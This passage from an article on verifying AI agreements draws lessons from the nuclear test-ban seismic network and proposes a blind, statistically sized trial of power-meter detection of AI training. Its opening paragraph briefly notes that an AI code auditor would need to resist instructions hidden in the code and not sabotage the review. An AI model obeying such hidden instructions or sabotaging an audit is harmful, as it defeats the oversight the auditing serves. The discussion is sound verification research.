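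Giving AI systems the confidential material would be a bigger step. The RAND paper points out that an AI auditor could examine secret code, design new tests as it went, and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human. This would partly achieve Daley's filterability. Software companies already use AI to look for bugs and security flaws in code, and Scher suggests adapting such tools to look for violations. The reviewing model would have to be competent, resist instructions hidden in the code, and not sabotage the review. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the review had covered all the code it was meant to.

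The best available model would probably come from a company that the agreement monitors, so each side could use its own model inside a jointly guarded data centre. Human analysts could then review the cases where the two models gave different results. This would not necessarily reduce the number of analysts, and better software has not done so at the IDC.

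## Testing the system before an agreement relies on it

When governments began negotiating the test-ban treaty in January 1994, an international group of scientists had been designing its seismic network for 17 years and had run two worldwide trials. AI monitoring has had no comparable preparation. The published error rates for recognising AI training from its power use come from simulations and a few laboratories.

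### The Group of Scientific Experts

An early dispute showed why governments needed shared tests. The first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, took place in Nevada in September 1957. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. After other scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But the same instrument had recorded many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours, so the recording was weak evidence that it had detected the explosion.

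Experts met occasionally in Geneva until 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. Sweden and several other countries pressed for a permanent body, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, among them Console, came from both sides of the Cold War. They had to specify a network of stations, a way to send the data, and centres to process them.

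The group ran three large tests, mostly using signals from natural earthquakes.

| Dates | Stations | Countries | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 | 37 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 | 34 | The same three and Canberra |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | 133 by mid-1996 | 49 by mid-1996 | Arlington, Virginia |

### What went wrong in 1984 and 1991

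In 1984 the stations sent only measurements, such as arrival times and wave sizes, mostly over the network that weather services use. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) reports that about a quarter of the data never reached any centre. The losses were worst in Africa, South America and the Pacific, where stations were already scarce. Eighty-nine per cent of the data from the northern hemisphere reached at least one centre, but only 44 per cent of the data from the southern hemisphere did. One message arrived 24 times, and nearly half of all messages contained some irregularity, which took staff hours to correct.

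The centres also disagreed about which events had occurred. Moscow listed 415 events in the main phase, Stockholm 761 and Washington 757. Moscow's list contained fewer than half of Stockholm's events. The centres had received different data and used different rules for what counted as an event. Their lists agreed more closely in the last two weeks, when the centres compared drafts before publishing.

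By 1991 the stations could send recordings of the waves as well as measurements, and fewer than 2 per cent of messages had format errors. According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the centres still could not match more than half of the reported signals to an event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many small quarry blasts that no other stations recorded. All four centres agreed on only about 40 per cent of the events in their final bulletins, and most bulletins came out a day or two late.

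An AI monitoring body could have the same problem if several governments analysed the readings separately. Two competent teams might still produce different lists of suspicious sites because one was missing some data or applied a different rule. A trial would reveal such differences before they could lead to an accusation.

### What passed into the treaty system

The group used a single data centre for the test that began in 1995. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reports that one centre could process all the data on time, but that recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected. In regions with enough stations, the network detected about as much as theory predicted. Its location estimates were less satisfactory and still needed considerable calibration to meet the goal of placing an event within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty lets inspectors search.

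Much of the test network became part of the treaty's network. According to the Conference on Disarmament, 32 of the 50 planned primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations were already running by 1996. The treaty's stations had to use the group's data format. The Arlington centre produced both automatic lists and reviewed bulletins like those the IDC issues today, and it transferred its software to Vienna in stages until early 2002. Many of the people it had trained later worked for the treaty organisation.

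The tests mainly checked whether many countries could reliably collect and process the same data. They did not show that the system could catch a country cheating, because nobody tried to hide an explosion during them, and in 1991 the group had "not yet" addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes.

### Calibrating with known explosions

Seismologists had recordings of real nuclear tests to help them tell explosions from earthquakes. The 1963 treaty had moved testing underground, but a 1987 NORSAR chart shows that it barely reduced the number of tests. Researchers therefore had decades of examples of the underground tests they needed to recognise. However, most came from a few sites, and the screening line based on them nearly failed in North Korea.

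Known explosions also help the IDC locate other events more accurately. The IDC's standard travel-time tables are approximate because seismic waves move faster through some regions than others. If engineers set off a chemical explosion at a known place and time, each station can measure the true travel time. When a wave arrives two seconds later than the table predicts, the IDC can subtract two seconds from future arrivals along the same path. For a wave travelling at eight kilometres a second, ignoring that delay would put the source about 16 kilometres too far from the station. Chemical explosions are useful for this because engineers can set them off in regions that have never had a nuclear test.

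This work continued long after the treaty opened for signature. According to NORSAR, an international effort to calibrate the network began in 1999 and included yearly seminars for five years. At one of them, described in NORSAR's *Seismic Event Location Calibration* (2001), 65 experts worked on travel times for individual regions.

The equivalent for AI would be a training run whose place, timing and size the monitors know. Nuclear tests have almost stopped, but companies legally train large models all the time. Unlike seismologists, AI monitors would therefore have plenty of new examples if the companies agreed to share them.

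### The data that AI monitors have now

Kimpson has published the data from the single-chip study's 62 runs. Other researchers can use the data to compare detection programs, but the data don't cover thousands of chips sharing a building with cooling equipment, batteries and other customers' work.

Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate that step. Their basic model adds up the power of all the jobs and a fixed overhead, and assumes the total reaches the meter unchanged. In the frequency range the program searches, the simulated variation from inference is about 10,000 times as strong as the meter's own noise, so the realism of the simulated inference matters far more than the quality of the meter.

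Measurements of whole facilities exist. Meta has recorded the power swings of its 83,000-chip cluster, and the power company Dominion has a year of high-speed grid readings. But to measure a detector's error rate, researchers also need a reliable log of what the chips were doing at each moment. Neither the simulations nor the laboratory studies include such a log from a large data centre.

### A blind trial

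A trial could replace the most doubtful assumptions with measurements. It might work as follows:

1. About 20 data centres volunteer. They use different chips, cooling systems and batteries, and some smooth their power.
2. An independent organiser draws up a secret schedule of training, inference and harmless work that resembles training. Observers check that each site follows it.
3. A meter at each site's main supply records the power. A second meter nearer the chips helps explain any training that the first one misses.
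4. The organiser removes site names and dates from the readings, so that analysts can't guess the schedule from company news.
5. At least two teams analyse the same readings, with programs and alarm thresholds that they fixed in advance.
6. The organiser compares their answers with the schedule and publishes every error rate with a confidence interval.

The organiser should record the program's flags and the analysts' decisions separately, along with the time each case took. Separate records would show how many false alarms the analysts remove and how many real training runs they wrongly dismiss.

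In some of the runs, a separate team that knows how the detection program works should try to defeat it. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, but cites earlier laboratory work in which disguise worked. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, detection fell to 43 per cent when the operator knew how the classifier worked and diluted a light form of fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught between 48 and 88 per cent of similar cases, though a second test raised this to at least 98 per cent. Testers should report error rates for disguised runs separately, because averaging them with those for easy cases would hide the weakness.

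### How many site-days the trial needs

The test that accumulates evidence over a day is designed to flag at most one innocent site in 1,000. To check this, the trial has to count innocent site-days, meaning days on which a site runs no undeclared large training. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of n such days without a false alarm would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

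So about 3,000 innocent site-days without a false alarm would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. Twenty sites could provide 4,000 site-days in 200 days, leaving 3,000 innocent ones if a quarter were set aside for training.

Even a good system could fail such a strict trial. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.02 per cent, a fifth of the claimed rate, it would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 3,000 days. A longer trial can allow for a few false alarms.

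| False alarms allowed | Innocent site-days needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 9,200 |

The same system would pass the last of these designs 96 per cent of the time. Testing forty sites would take about ten months. The organiser has to choose the number of sites in advance, because otherwise the trial's supporters could keep extending it until the result looked good.

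These figures assume that false alarms occur independently, but an innocent site whose work resembles training would cause one every day, so the number of sites tested matters more than the number of days. If none of 20 tested sites has this problem, up to 14 per cent of all sites could still have it. In the earlier example, a rate of 2 per cent made most flags false, and ruling out that rate would require testing 149 sites and finding none with the problem.

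The trial could instead monitor 150 sites for four weeks, which gives about as many site-days as 20 sites over 200 days. A four-week trial would miss patterns that appear only a few times a year, and the seismologists' experience suggests recruiting 150 sites would be slow. But many of them could be ordinary data centres that only serve finished models, where the trial would need little more than a meter and someone to confirm what the site was doing.

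Measuring detection takes fewer days but costs more. If the system catches all of 59 hidden runs, the true detection rate is at least 95 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Each type of disguise would need its own 59 runs. If each run occupied 10,000 H100s for a day at $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $480,000, and a set of 59 would cost about $28 million. Companies could avoid most of this expense by using training they had already planned and letting the organiser choose the days.

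### Repeating the trial

Test results would become outdated quickly. New chips or training methods may change the power pattern, and an update to power-smoothing software could suddenly remove it. A full trial every year seems a reasonable minimum, with extra checks whenever a new type of chip, major training method or smoothing software comes into wide use.

The extra checks could be small, such as ten known training runs that the monitors arrange on the new hardware. If the detection rate had fallen to 50 per cent, the system would catch all ten about one time in 1,000, so the monitors would almost certainly notice the fall. They would miss a fall to 80 per cent about one time in nine. In Kimpson's laboratory, this kind of check clearly exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged 0.17 per cent of known training instead of 100 per cent. The check did not expose every fault, so it can't replace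 the full trial.

The organiser could also keep the trial running and replace some of the sites every few months. Similarly, the seismic test that began in 1995 ran for five years, and the Arlington centre added new functions every few months while continuing to publish its bulletins.

### Who could run it

Daley argues that joint testing should start before governments settle on treaty positions. He considers the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model, because it took two decades and could build on existing arms-control institutions. For AI, he suggests short testing cycles that might begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers, hardware security experts and independent scientists could take part. He also wants the organisers to disclose their funding and agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test.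 Sensitive methods could stay secret as long as the conclusions and their uncertainty were published.

Publicly funded computing centres would be good first volunteers because they have fewer trade secrets than AI companies. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, on which researchers trained the open model Apertus, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, which makes it about the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. Public centres may differ from commercial ones, so cloud companies would have to join the tests before anyone applied the results to commercial data centres.

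The Group of Scientific Experts also shows how rivals could divide the work. Moscow and Washington each ran a data centre and analysed the tests independently, while the chairman came from Sweden and the scientific secretary from Norway. The group kept working despite political disagreement about its role. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) noted that some delegations wanted to tie the group's work to progress on a treaty, while others said this lay outside its technical responsibilities. In an AI trial, American and Chinese teams could each analyse the same readings, and a third country could keep the schedule until both had submitted their answers.
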